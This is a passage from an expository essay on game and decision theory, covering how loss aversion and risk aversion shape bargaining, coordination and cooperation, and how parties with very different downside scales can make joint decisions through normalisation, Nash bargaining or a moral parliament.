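| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
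| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays her 3 of his 8 units. If both write "dare", the contract specifies a lottery in which both actually dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise, for an average payoff of −2 each.

Every payoff under the contract is half the original payoff plus 2.5. This kind of change doesn't affect how an expected utility maximiser ranks gambles, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players will write down whatever they would have done without the contract. Neither player then does worse, and the outcome that both fear most improves the most.

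The assumption holds only if the payoffs already reflect each player's attitudes to loss and risk. Suppose the payoffs are amounts of money, and player 1 counts negative amounts double. In the original game, he would dare if he thought the chance of player 2 daring was below about 9.5 percent. Under the contract, he would dare if he thought it was below 12.5 percent, because the contract reduces the loss that deterred him. A contract that is safe for two people who value money linearly could therefore encourage a loss-averse person to take more risks. To avoid this, the contract would have to adjust the payments to how he values gains and losses, which the other player may not know.

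*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) considers players who act through computer programs that can read each other's code. If the programs' default choices would lead to a bad outcome, the programs can renegotiate and look for one that both players prefer. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players sell an outsider a financial contract whose value depends on how the game turns out. Under mild assumptions, this makes a safe improvement possible in nearly any game where one side's gain isn't always exactly the other's loss. In their simulations with randomly generated games, letting players pay each other made safe improvements more common and larger.

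Having more safe improvements to choose from can create a new dispute. In the Chicken game, another contract, also safe for both players, could raise player 1's payoff by 1.9 in every outcome and player 2's by 0.1. If player 1 is sure that he will dare and player 2 will swerve, the contract in the table gains him nothing, so he will insist on this one. Player 2 could propose the same contract with the gains swapped. If they can't agree on a contract, they play the original game, in which both could get −9.

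A player who mainly fears that outcome will prefer the contract in the table, which improves it by 7 units. But she would also sign the one that gives her only 0.1 if she believed the alternative was no contract.

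## Trust and coordination when being let down hurts most

Even when nobody makes threats, people who fear a bad outcome may find it hard to rely on each other, because a partner can cause that outcome by failing to turn up, refusing to back down or breaking a promise. Fear discourages people from cooperating when cooperation exposes them to the outcome they fear, but encourages them to cooperate when refusing would expose them to it.

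Three simple games show how this works. Unless stated otherwise, the reference point is zero, so payoffs below zero count λ times. With λ = 1 there is no loss aversion, and λ = 2 is close to the average of published estimates. A k that multiplies only negative totals has the same effect. (Payoffs and examples without a named source are invented.)

### Joining in

The *stag hunt* is named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either could catch a hare alone. Suppose two people each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to work on a joint project or stick to a safe task.

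| Her choice | Partner joins | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Join | 4 | −2 |
| Play safe | 1 | 1 |

If both join, neither would gain by switching alone, and the same is true if both play safe. Game theorists call such an outcome a *Nash equilibrium*. Both people prefer the one in which they join, but joining alone is the worst thing that can happen to either of them. If she thinks her partner will join with probability q, joining is worthwhile when

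4q − 2λ(1 − q) ≥ 1, or equivalently q ≥ (1 + 2λ)/(4 + 2λ)

She has to be at least 50 percent confident in her partner when λ = 1, 62.5 percent when λ = 2, and 87.5 percent when λ = 10.

*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) measures the same thing using the probability that the partner plays safe. The *basin of attraction* of joining is the highest such probability at which joining is still the better choice. Here it shrinks from 50 percent to 37.5 percent and then 12.5 percent as λ rises from 1 to 2 to 10. If the basin is larger than one half, joining is *risk-dominant*, meaning it is the better choice for someone who thinks her partner is equally likely to join or play safe. With λ = 1 the two choices tie, and any loss aversion makes playing safe risk-dominant.

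More caution can't reverse this, because playing safe yields 1 for certain. *Playing it Safe* (2023) gives a more general payoff condition for such games, under which a risk-dominant equilibrium stays risk-dominant no matter how much more risk-averse the players become.

Some people's fear can also deter people who don't share it. Suppose 60 percent of a large group have λ = 2, the rest have λ = 1, and everyone starts out believing that 60 percent of the group will join. That isn't enough for those with λ = 2, so they play safe. Once the others realise this, they expect at most 40 percent to join. They need 50 percent, so they play safe too.

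As in bargaining, the reference point matters. If she compares each outcome with the 1 unit she could have had for certain, joining alone feels like a loss of 3, and with λ = 2 she needs to be 67 percent confident that her partner will join. If she instead takes the project's success for granted, her reference point is 4. Playing safe then also feels like a loss, so λ multiplies both sides of the comparison and she needs only 50 percent confidence, however large λ is. Loss aversion may therefore do less harm between partners who are used to succeeding together.

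A guarantee can remove the problem. If a third party promises to cover the loss of anyone who joins alone, the worst outcome of joining is 0, and she will join if she is 25 percent confident that her partner will too, whatever her λ. Her partner could instead promise to pay her 3 units if he lets her down. She would then get at least 1 unit by joining, which is what she gets by playing safe. The promise also gives him a stronger reason to join, and he pays nothing if he does.

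### Backing down

*Hawk-dove*, also called Chicken, is a game in which two people each choose to press a claim (hawk) or yield (dove), and both do worst if both press.

| Her choice | Other plays hawk | Other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −5 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

The best choice for each is the opposite of what the other does. If neither has any reason to expect the other to yield, they may both choose at random. In the equilibrium of this kind, each plays hawk just often enough that the other doesn't mind which action to take. If p is that probability, then

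4(1 − p) − 5λp = 2(1 − p), which gives p = 2/(2 + 5λ)

As λ rises from 1 to 2 for both players, p falls from about 29 percent to 17 percent, and the chance of a fight falls from about 8 percent to 3 percent. Because fights are rarer, each player's average payoff, counting losses at face value, rises from 1.43 to 1.81.

The situation changes when only one player is afraid. Suppose A has λ = 2 and B has λ = 1. A will play hawk only if she thinks the chance of B doing so is below 17 percent, whereas B will play hawk if he thinks the chance of A doing so is below 29 percent. To predict who gives way, we can use game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's general definition of risk dominance. As *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) explains, we multiply together what each player would lose by departing from an equilibrium alone, and the equilibrium with the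 larger product is risk-dominant.

| Outcome | Hawk's loss from switching | Dove's loss from switching | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A presses, B yields | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| B presses, A yields | 2 | 10 | 20 |

The second product is larger because A would lose twice as much by switching to hawk as B would. Risk dominance therefore selects the outcome in which B gets 4 and A gets nothing. When the players are equally loss-averse, the products are equal, and risk dominance selects the equilibrium in which both choose at random. *Risk-Dominant Equilibrium in Quantum Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024) shows this for the symmetric version of the game.

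The random equilibrium still exists when only A is loss-averse, but in it A, who fears a fight more, is the more aggressive player. Each player's choices have to keep the other indifferent, so A plays hawk 29 percent of the time and B plays it 17 percent. Osborne's model of waiting for the other side to give in has a similar result. It's hard to believe that two people who know each other's fears would settle into this pattern, so risk dominance seems the better guide here.

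A loses her caution if she thinks of the full 4 units as already hers. Every other outcome is then a loss, so λ no longer affects her choice and she is as willing to fight as B. This resembles the plaintiff who wouldn't settle because he regarded the whole claim as his.

A could also propose tossing a coin to decide who presses and who yields. Each would get 2 on average, and neither would gain by ignoring the result. But if B already expects A to yield, he has no reason to give up a sure 4 for the coin toss.

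### Meeting again

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets −3. A selfish player has no reason to cooperate if the game is played once, but can have one if it is repeated.

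Suppose each player follows a strategy called *grim*: cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. It may reflect impatience, or the chance that there will be another round. Cooperating forever is worth 2/(1 − δ). Defecting brings 4 at once and then −1 in every later round, each counted λ times. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile if

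2/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 − λδ/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ 2/(4 + λ)

A player who hates losses has more to fear from punishment, so she can be trusted to cooperate even if she cares little about the future. The weight she needs to give to the future falls from 0.4 when her loss aversion, λ, is 1 to 0.33 when λ is 2 and 0.14 when λ is 10.

Van Assen and Snijders (2010), in *The effect of nonlinear utility on behaviour in repeated prisoner's dilemmas*, reach a similar conclusion in a more general analysis. Risk aversion improves the conditions for cooperation, and loss aversion does too, but only if the game has both positive and negative payoffs. If every payoff were a loss, the loss-aversion coefficient λ would cancel out and have no effect on those conditions.

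This calculation assumes she is sure her partner follows grim. If he might defect from the start, she risks getting −3 in the first round. Suppose he follows grim with probability q and otherwise always defects, and she must choose between the same two strategies. As Dal Bó and colleagues point out, simplifying a repeated dilemma in this way turns it into a stag hunt. The table shows how high q must be for her to cooperate.

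| Weight on the next round (δ) | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 86% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 22% | 30% |

Loss aversion makes a short-sighted player more willing to trust and a patient player less willing. At δ = 0.5, 2 units in every round are worth as much as 4 units now, so the gains from cooperating and defecting cancel out. Only losses remain, and λ multiplies them all equally, so changing it doesn't affect which choice is better. A more patient player has a lot to gain from cooperating, but a larger λ makes the risk of exploitation weigh more heavily against those gains. A less patient player needs the threat of punishment to cooperate, and a larger λ makes that punishment worse.

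Dal Bó (2004) had participants play prisoner's dilemmas in which chance decided whether there would be another round. The prospect of further rounds significantly reduced defection, by about as much as the theory predicts.

### Stag hunts in the laboratory

How much people stand to lose if their partner lets them down has a large effect on what they do in stag hunts. Dal Bó and colleagues combined data on 970 participants from eight earlier experiments and found that people joined less often when they stood to lose more by joining alone. In a new experiment, students at Brown University played 16 stag hunts in each of 15 periods, with a new partner each period. Each player got 90 points if both joined and 60 if both played safe, while the other payoffs varied. The table covers the four games in which someone who played safe while their partner joined got 45 points.

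| Payoff for joining alone | Joined in the first period | Joined in the last period |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 84% | 96% |
| 30 points | 74% | 80% |
| 20 points | 59% | 40% |
| 10 points | 43% | 19% |

The gap widened with experience, as students learned to join when it was fairly safe and gave up joining when it wasn't. But groups playing the same game could also end up behaving differently. In one game where joining was risk-dominant, over 90 percent of the students in one session came to join, while in another session the share fell below 20 percent.

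Attitudes to risk mattered much less than the payoffs. Each point was worth 35 cents in some sessions and a 1 percent chance of winning $35 in others. Roth used this lottery-ticket method to remove the effect of risk aversion from bargaining. If risk aversion had been discouraging students from joining in, more of them should have joined in during the lottery sessions. Behaviour differed significantly between the two payment methods in only three of the 16 games in the first period and in none by the last.

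That result is weaker evidence about loss aversion, because nobody in the experiment could lose money. Even a student who joined alone got at least 10 points, worth $3.50 or a 10 percent chance of the prize.

In *Patience, Cognitive Skill, and Coordination in the Repeated Stag Hunt*, Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel (2013) tested whether players' risk aversion, measured separately, was linked to their choices. Students at George Mason University played ten rounds of the stag hunt with the same partner, then chose between pairs of lotteries. Among 167 of them, risk aversion had no significant effect on how often they joined. Students whose risk tolerance was one standard deviation higher were less than 3 percentage points more likely to join, and the difference almost disappeared after the researchers adjusted for personality, sex and other traits. The estimates for pairs were imprecise, so risk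 aversion could still have a moderate effect on whether both partners join.

Patience was a better predictor. The researchers measured it by asking students to choose between $10 the next day and a larger sum a week later. When a pair's average patience was one standard deviation higher, both partners were about 15 percentage points more likely to join.

Al-Ubaydli and colleagues suggest a reason why risk aversion might not matter in their game. Students learned only what they had earned in each round. Someone who played safe earned the same amount whatever her partner did, so only those who joined could tell what their partners had done. With several rounds to come, joining may have been worth the risk for that information alone. An earlier study by Al-Ubaydli, using a modified game with only three rounds, did find that risk-averse people joined less, but it didn't control for other traits.

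In *Behavioral Determinants of Play in a Stag-Hunt Coordination Game*, Kos (2012) looked only at the first round of a repeated game, before players had any experience of each other. None of the commonly used measures of risk attitude explained the players' choices, though this was a pilot study.

### Cautious people in prisoner's dilemmas

Results from prisoner's dilemma experiments are less consistent. Sabater-Grande and Georgantzis (2002) found in *Accounting for risk aversion in repeated prisoners' dilemma games* that more risk-averse people cooperated less. Their participants cooperated a little under half of the time.

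Two later experiments at the University of Bonn suggest that the direction of the effect depends on how cooperative other people are. In one, 96 students played 20 rounds with each of two partners, for payoffs that made cooperation fairly attractive. They cooperated about 70 percent of the time in the first 20 rounds, and the more risk-averse students cooperated somewhat more (a correlation of 0.21). In the other, 73 students were assigned payoffs either very favourable or very unfavourable to cooperation. Under the favourable payoffs, students cooperated 80 percent of the time, and the correlation with risk aversion was 0.41. Under the unfavourable ones, they cooperated 28 percent of the time, and the correlation was close to zero.

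In both experiments, risk-averse students cooperated more only when they expected their partner to cooperate. This fits the risks in the repeated game. Defecting is risky when a partner will probably cooperate, because it could end a steady income, while cooperating is risky when the partner will probably defect. The samples were small, and the correlation in the first experiment only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

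Without future rounds, fear of punishment can't encourage cooperation. In a one-shot dilemma, also played by 96 students in Bonn, neither loss aversion nor risk aversion predicted cooperation by itself. Both became significant only in a model that included several other motives and an interaction between the two attitudes. Students' beliefs about how many others would cooperate predicted cooperation more reliably.

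Van Assen and Snijders tested their theory by measuring participants' utility functions and having them play repeated dilemmas with no fixed end. Risk aversion promoted cooperation, and loss aversion possibly did too. They found no evidence that a concave utility function promoted cooperation, although their theory predicted that it would.

Caution about lotteries may be a poor measure of caution about people. *Coordination and Cooperation* reports that researchers have had little success finding personal characteristics that predict who tries to cooperate in indefinitely repeated games. However, people who choose the risky, efficient action in a stag hunt are significantly more likely to cooperate in those games. The paper suggests this is because some people are less troubled by uncertainty about what others will do. That would fit the result at Brown, where turning payoffs into lottery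 tickets changed little. So someone choosing a partner would probably learn more from a candidate's behavior in earlier joint projects than from whether the candidate buys insurance.

None of these experiments used hawk-dove, so they don't test the prediction that the more fearful player gives way.

### Wanting to be sure of making a difference

Caution can also cause trouble among people who fully trust each other and share a goal. Suppose 1,000 donors want to save as many lives as possible. Each can either save one life for certain or take an independent gamble with a 1 percent chance of saving 200. The gamble saves two lives on average, but a donor who takes it has a 99 percent chance of saving nobody.

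If each donor's utility is the square root of the number of lives she saves herself, the sure life is worth 1 to her and the gamble is worth 0.14. Much milder risk aversion would lead to the same choice. So all 1,000 donors choose the sure life and save 1,000 lives in total. If they had all gambled, they would have saved 2,000 on average, with about a 93 percent chance of saving more than 1,000 and a 3 percent chance of saving fewer.

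Many independent gambles average out, so the group faces little risk even though each donor faces a lot. A donor with square-root utility over the *total* number of lives saved would take the gamble, whatever she expected the others to do.

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, call the donors' attitude *difference-making risk aversion*. They measure the difference someone makes by how much better the outcome is than if she had done nothing. In their own example, this attitude leads two people to a result that is certain to be worse than one they could have reached. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe option, which saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. If both choose the risky option, exactly one of them succeeds, so together they save four lives and do no harm. But if each is sufficiently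 averse to the risk of saving nobody himself, both choose the safe option, and they save four lives but do the harm twice.

Greaves and colleagues call this *strong collective defeat*. A set of preferences leads to it if, in some situation where everyone agrees on the probabilities, every Nash equilibrium is certain to turn out worse than some other combination of choices. They prove that this can't happen to people who maximise the expected value of the same utility function over outcomes. (In the example of the 1,000 donors, playing safe is only very likely to be worse, because the gambles are independent.)

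The same attitude can mislead someone acting alone. In another of their examples, the world will have a value of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. One option raises these values to 20 and 10. Another leaves the heads value at 10 and raises the tails value to slightly more than 20, say 21. The second option is better for the world because it offers even chances of 10 and 21 instead of 10 and 20. But the first option always adds 10, while the second adds either nothing or 21, so someone who is risk-averse about her own contribution may choose the first.

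Aversion to unknown probabilities has a similar effect. Suppose two people can each bet on a ball from an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls, or on a ball from an urn with an unknown mixture. One wins if the ball is red and the other if it is black. A win saves ten lives with the first urn and slightly more with the second. If both choose the second urn, exactly one of them will win, so the total number of lives saved is certain. Yet each may choose the first urn because she knows her own chances with it.

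It is unclear how common this attitude is among real donors. Greaves and colleagues rely on anecdotes about people who spread their donations over several charities, or who avoid causes where success is unlikely but would matter enormously. They suggest that such people may partly want their own lives to be meaningful, which is different from wanting the world to be better.

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* separates aversion to the worst states of the world from aversion to one's own actions doing no good or causing harm. Someone who weights downside risk very heavily may have only the first kind of aversion. She could happily take a 1 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe, even though she would almost certainly achieve nothing.

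Differences in how averse people are to risk in the state of the world can also cause problems. Greaves and colleagues describe two people, Hong and Liu, who agree on how good each outcome is. Hong is risk-averse about the total number of lives saved and Liu is risk-neutral. A coin flip determines how many lives each pair of choices will save. The table adds specific numbers to their example.

| Choices | Lives saved if heads | Lives saved if tails |
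|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 50 | 150 |
| Hong chooses B, Liu chooses A | 98 | 98 |
| Hong chooses A, Liu chooses B | 1 | 201 |
| Both choose B | 49 | 149 |

If Hong has square-root utility, she prefers B whatever Liu does, because it reduces the risk. Liu also prefers B whatever Hong does, because it saves one more life on average. But when both choose B, Hong gives up lives to remove a risk that Liu puts back. They save one life fewer than if both had chosen A, whichever way the coin lands. They are in a prisoner's dilemma even though they want the same thing. A binding agreement to choose A would help both.

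The forum post *Better difference-making views* proposes changes to difference-making risk aversion itself. One is to compare outcomes in order from worst to best, regardless of which would happen together. In the coin-flip example, doing nothing gives 0 and 10, the first option gives 10 and 20, and the second gives 10 and 21. By this measure, the first option adds 10 and 10 and the second adds 10 and 11, so the second is better.

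The 1,000 donors could also put their money into a common fund that takes all the gambles. If each donor counted a thousandth of the fund's results as her own, she would save two lives on average, with only a 3 percent chance of saving less than one. With square-root utility, she would prefer this to saving one life for certain. But pooling the money helps only if she counts her contribution this way. If she instead compares the outcome with what would have happened without her donation, she still has a 99 percent chance of having changed nothing. Greaves and colleagues agree that a group avoids strong collective defeat if its members are averse to risk in the difference they make together. But they wonder why anyone who adopted this group perspective would care only about what one group achieves, rather than how well things go overall.

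## Joint decisions when one party's scale has a very long downside

Donors who pool their money, like any partners, need a way to rank options when they disagree. One way is for each to score every option and then add up the scores. Because utilities have no common unit, this requires deciding how many of one person's points equal one of another's. That decision matters a great deal when one party's scale runs much further down than the other's, and the Nash solution avoids it.

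### One catastrophe on two scales

Suppose Dora and Umar run a fund together. They can adopt policy a or policy b, and either policy might carry some risk of a catastrophe, c. Dora is downside-focused and scores c at −1,000. (Dora, Umar and their scores are invented.)

| Outcome | Dora | Umar | Raw sum | Dora, 0 to 1 | Umar, 0 to 1 | Sum, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
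| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 | 1.999 |
| c | −1,000 | −1 | −1,001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Umar and Dora add their raw scores, a and b tie, so the fund always picks the option with the lower chance of c. Umar would accept up to a 50 percent chance of c to get b instead of a, but the fund would reject b if it added even a one-in-a-billion chance of c. The fund follows Dora's preference on every choice that changes the chance of c by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

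They might instead adjust each scale to run from 0 to 1. Dora's preference for a over b then shrinks to about 0.001, while Umar's preference for b is 0.5, so b wins. Dora also loses her greater influence over the risk of catastrophe, because c is now about 1 unit worse than b for each of them. The fund would choose b over a, even if a carried no risk and b had nearly a 25 percent chance of causing c.

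Dora can gain by lying under either method. With raw scores, she gains influence by exaggerating her fear of c. With scales from 0 to 1, she would do better by understating it. If she claimed to dread c no more than Umar does, policies a and b would tie, so the fund would again pick whichever had the lower chance of c. The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that any way of putting utilities on a common scale is vulnerable to lying if it respects unanimous preferences and doesn't make one party a dictator.

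The same is true of immunity to irrelevant options. If Dora and Umar leave c off the list, both scales run between a and b, and the policies tie again. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives a more realistic example. Abdullah, who makes grants for a philanthropic programme, is divided between a view on which all sentient animals count and one on which only humans do. The table gives each view's scores for four applications, and the sums if Abdullah rescales each view's scores to run from 0 to 1 and weights the views equally.

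| Application | All animals count | Only humans count | Sum without the rat research | Sum with the rat research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 | 1.40 | 1.83 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 | – | 0.00 |

Neither view would fund the rat research, but adding it as an option moves the grant from the disease project to the cash transfers. The new option stretches the first view's scale downwards, which shrinks the differences between the other three options on that scale.

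Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest comparing the scales only across options on the Pareto frontier, which would exclude the rat research. For Dora and Umar, that means comparing the scales only across a and b, where their raw scores already run from 0 to 1. If they keep those scales when they face risky choices, all their joint decisions will again be determined by Dora's fear.

### Giving each view an equal say

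In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue for equalising the variance of each party's scores instead of the range. They mainly discuss *moral uncertainty*, in which one person is unsure which moral theory is right, but they think their arguments also bear on comparisons between people. Their guiding idea is that if someone is equally confident in two theories, those theories should have equal influence.

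Stretching every scale to run from 0 to 1 can violate this idea badly. In their example, Sophie is 99 percent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 percent confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. When both scales run from 0 to 1, the lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so Sophie should tell the truth. Like Dora, the utilitarian theory loses its influence because most of its scale covers outcomes that rarely come up.

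There are two arguments for equalising the variance of theories' scores. The first treats each option as an axis on a graph, so that a theory's scores become a point. A theory that gives every option the same score has no influence on the decision, so one can measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest point where all scores are equal. If this is ordinary straight-line distance, theories have equal influence when their scores have the same variance. Other distance measures lead to other rules, including the 0-to-1 scale. The second argument comes from the study of voting power and is based on how much a small increase in a theory's weight would improve decisions by that theory's own standards, averaged over the possible situations. Equalising variance is the only method that makes this improvement the same for every theory.

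MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord also consider views like Dora's, on which most options are nearly as good as possible and a few are terrible. They reject two earlier proposals because they see no reason to treat such a view differently from its mirror image, on which a few options are wonderful. One proposal equalised the distance from the average score to the best, which favours views like Dora's. The other equalised the distance from the worst score to the average, which has the opposite bias.

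Normalising by variance doesn't help Dora if a, b and c count equally in the calculation. Her preference for a over b is then worth 0.002 standard deviations, compared with 1.22 for Umar's preference for b. But MacAskill and his co-authors weight each option by the probability the decision-maker originally gave to facing it, so catastrophes should presumably get very little weight. The last column below gives the highest chance of c at which the fund would still choose b over the safe option a.

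| Weight on c in the variance | Dora's preference for a over b | Umar's preference for b over a | Highest chance of c accepted with b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 0.002 | 1.22 | 27 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.03 | 1.99 | 5.5 percent |
| 1 in a million | 0.89 | 2.00 | 0.12 percent |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

As c is given less weight, the result moves from something like the 0-to-1 scale towards the raw sum. So variance normalisation does little to settle how much Dora's fear should count until the parties agree on how typical a catastrophe is.

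They could avoid that question by recalculating the scales for each decision, using only the options then available. MacAskill and his co-authors reject this approach because it can lead a group to choose a over b, b over c and c over a. The approach also treats every decision as equally important. If Dora and Umar had to choose between a and a version of b with a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, the two options would tie.

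Someone with extremely strong preferences could dominate every joint decision if the others took her raw scores at face value, and they might reasonably call that unfair even if they believed her. Fairness is a weaker concern when the parties are theories, because a critic might say that some theories just have higher stakes than others and that nobody can be unfair to a theory.

### Bargaining and the moral parliament

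Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid a common scale by treating moral theories as bargainers. They use a version of the Nash solution that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

where each u is a theory's score for an option, each d is its score at the disagreement point, and each p is the person's confidence in the theory. For Dora and Umar, the p's could be their shares of control over the fund, say one half each.

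Moral theories in one person's head have no natural disagreement point, so somebody has to choose one, and that choice affects the result. If the disagreement point is c, Dora gains 1,001 from a and 1,000 from b, while Umar gains 1 from a and 2 from b. The product of their gains is 1,001 for a and 2,000 for b, so the solution is b. If the disagreement point is instead the worst each could get from a choice between a and b, which is 0 for both, the solution is a coin flip between a and b.

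With that second disagreement point, they would still flip a coin if b had a 40 percent chance of causing c. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that when there are only two options and each side prefers a different one, this method gives each side a chance of getting its preferred option equal to its share of control, however much either has at stake.

Dora can do better if they settle several matters at once. Suppose they must also decide whether to take a precaution that would cut the chance of c by 1 percentage point under either policy. Dora values it at 10, while Umar thinks its drawbacks outweigh its benefits by 0.1.

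| Package | Dora | Umar |
|---|---|---|
| a with the precaution | 11 | −0.1 |
| b with the precaution | 10 | 0.9 |
| a without the precaution | 1 | 0 |
| b without the precaution | 0 | 1 |

If they flip a coin on each question separately, Dora's average score is 5.5 and Umar's is 0.45. If they bargain over both questions together, the Nash solution is b with the precaution, which gives Dora 10 and Umar 0.9. Each gets the outcome they prefer on the question that matters more to them, and both scores roughly double.

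Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a similar example but treat this dependence on how decisions are grouped as a flaw, because nobody can consider all of her decisions at once and any smaller grouping is arbitrary. A sum with fixed weights gives the same answer whether separable issues are decided together or separately. For two people negotiating, though, the dependence on grouping is a good reason to put safety and ordinary business on the same agenda.

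The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *moral parliament* has a similar aim. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote. If Dora's side had 49 of 100 seats, it would lose every vote under majority voting without bargaining, even votes on catastrophes. In Bostrom's version, delegates bargain as if an option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, so even a small faction has something to trade. Dora's delegates could give up their votes for option a in return for votes for the precaution. If the agenda contained only a and b, they would have nothing to offer.

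Another possibility is to divide the resources first. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores an internal bargaining approach in which each theory receives resources in proportion to one's confidence in it and can then bargain with the others. Dora could put her half of the fund into preventing c. This approach is harder to apply when both parties must share a single policy.

In a 2019 version of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one way of adding normalised scores. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question which is better.

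### Adding value vectors

Tomasik suggests a simple way to combine values according to each side's power. Each value system is a vector, a list of the weights it puts on things such as happiness, knowledge or paperclips. To score a change in the world, one multiplies each part of the change by its weight and adds the results. Following a suggestion by Adrian Hutter, Tomasik lets the length of each vector represent how many people hold the values, or how much power they have. The sum of the vectors is then a candidate compromise.

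Setting each vector's length to represent power is another way of choosing a common scale, and it has the same problem as the others. Suppose Dora's exchange rate is k = 1,000, Umar's is k = 1, and they are equally powerful. Their vectors over good and bad have directions (1, −1,000) and (1, −1). If both vectors have length 1, their sum has an exchange rate of about 2.4. Now suppose they measure suffering in units one thousandth the size. Their preferences are the same, but the same procedure gives a joint exchange rate of about 415 per original unit.

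It is also unclear how to use the sum. In Tomasik's earlier case of a paperclip-maker with twice the power of a staple-maker, the sum is (2, 1), which he interprets as two-thirds of the metal for paperclips and one-third for staples. But a group that used (2, 1) as its scoring rule would value each paperclip at two staples and, if a paperclip and a staple took the same amount of metal, would make only paperclips. The sum works as a compromise here only if it describes how to divide the resources.

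Tomasik also acknowledges that the vectors can't represent risk aversion or any values that aren't a linear sum of their components, and that the sum leaves out bargaining leverage, such as the staple-maker's ability to fit paperclips inside its staples.

### A scale based on rank

The most recent proposal, Echenique and Núñez's *Compromise by "Multimatum"* (2026), does not use utility units. It scores an option for each party by the share of all possible options which that party considers no better. An option that beats 90 percent of the alternatives scores 0.9, whoever is judging. The compromise is the option that maximises the lower of the two parties' scores.

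This works only if there is a continuous range of options. Echenique and Núñez apply it to lotteries over three outcomes, which fits Dora and Umar's case. One such lottery gives a with probability t and b otherwise. If every lottery over a, b and c counts equally, Dora prefers a share (1 − t)²/1,001 of them to this one, and Umar prefers a share t²/2. The compromise makes the two shares equal, which happens when t is about 0.043. The chosen lottery therefore gives b with a probability of about 96 percent, and each of them would prefer fewer than one in a thousand of the possible lotteries to it.

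Dora again does badly because of her fear of c. Nearly all lotteries give c a high enough probability to horrify her, so b ranks almost as high for her as a does. If she scored c at −1, as Umar does, the compromise would give each policy an equal chance.

As with variance, the outcome depends on which possibilities count as typical. When all lotteries count equally, the average one has a one-third chance of catastrophe. If Dora and Umar considered only lotteries with at most a 0.1 percent chance of c, the probability of a would rise to about 27 percent, and if they left out c entirely, it would be 50 percent. Echenique and Núñez prove that any efficient outcome can be the compromise under some weighting, except those where one party gets its favourite option.

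The proposal also includes a procedure for reaching the compromise, called the multimatum. The first party proposes a set of options. The second either picks one of them or replies with a set at least as large, from which the first must pick. If Dora offered only a few of her favourite lotteries, Umar could reply with an equally small set of his own favourites, so she does better to make a generous offer. In equilibrium, the two always reach a compromise.

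An arbitrator could run this procedure without asking Dora how much she fears c, so she has no opportunity to lie about it. But somebody still has to decide how to measure the size of a set, and the procedure is only for two parties. It also has no disagreement point, so a party that could do better alone might refuse to take part.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a group has to rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Every member must rank gambles by expected utility, and so must the group. They must all use the same probabilities. Finally, the group must be indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The group's utility function then has the form

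W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + constant

and both weights are positive if the group also sides with any member whose preference nobody else opposes.

Because of the last condition, the group's score for an option can depend only on the members' scores for that option. If a coin flip decides between any two options, each member values the flip at the midpoint of her two scores, and the group values it at the midpoint of its own two. So the function that turns members' scores into the group's score must turn midpoints into midpoints. The same goes for other odds, and only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property.

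Dora can still rank gambles by expected utility when k is large, even if she dreads c a thousand times more than she likes a. But a lexical view causes trouble, because no finite score can represent the harm it puts first. If such a view gets any weight, it determines the outcome of every choice that affects the chance of that harm.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, so Dora and Umar would have to bargain over them. Adding raw scores counts each of Dora's points the same as one of Umar's, while the 0-to-1 scale counts it as about a five-hundredth of one. A weight between these two may suit them better. If each of Dora's points counts for a tenth of one of Umar's, the outcomes a, b and c score 0.1, 1 and −101. Umar then gets b when it is safe, but the fund rejects b if its chance of causing c is above about 0.9 percent.

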